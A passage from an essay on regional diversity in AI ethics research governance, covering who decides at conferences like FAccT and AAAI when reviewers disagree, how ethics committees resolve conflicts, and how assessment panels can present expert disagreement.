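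Neither body gives much direct evidence about engagement between AI ethics researchers. An assessment, unlike a joint statement, requires its writers to read other people's work. But writers who search mainly in English will mostly summarize English-language research, whatever their nationality. A member from Beijing adds most by bringing in Chinese-language studies that the others would not have found. Readers could check whether this happens by counting the non-English references and seeing whether researchers elsewhere begin to cite them.

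### Who decides when reviewers disagree

Organisers can recruit reviewers from every region and still leave the final decision to people from one region. At FAccT, area chairs decide after reading the reviews and need not follow the scores. In 2026, some authors were confused when area chairs recommended rejecting their papers despite positive reviews. AAAI's bonus for regional diversity applied to ordinary and senior reviewers but not to the area chairs, who recommended which papers to accept. Zhang and colleagues estimate that editors at *Science*, rather than reviewers, account for at least two thirds of the link between authors' characteristics and acceptance after peer review.

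Suppose two reviewers recommend accepting a paper on policing in India, but the only reviewer who works in India says the authors misunderstood how police record arrests. If the area chair simply averages the scores, the conference will ignore the person it recruited for her local knowledge. The chair should have to answer her objection in writing or find a second reviewer who knows the country. The chair may still have good reasons to overrule a regional reviewer, who can be wrong about the mathematics or protective of a local practice.

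When two ethics committees disagree about a study, the stricter decision stands in practice, because either committee can stop the study. This protects participants when one committee is careless or under political pressure, but it also lets a committee block research that would embarrass its government. For example, a researcher studying police surveillance may be unable to get approval from a public university in the country concerned. The TRUST code's rule needs an exception for such cases, and an independent panel with members from outside the country could decide when to use it.

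A panel can assess evidence without reaching a single verdict. The International AI Safety Report describes where experts disagree, and a panel could go further by naming the studies each side relies on. A reader in São Paulo could then look up a Chinese study that the majority had rejected and decide whether the majority was right.
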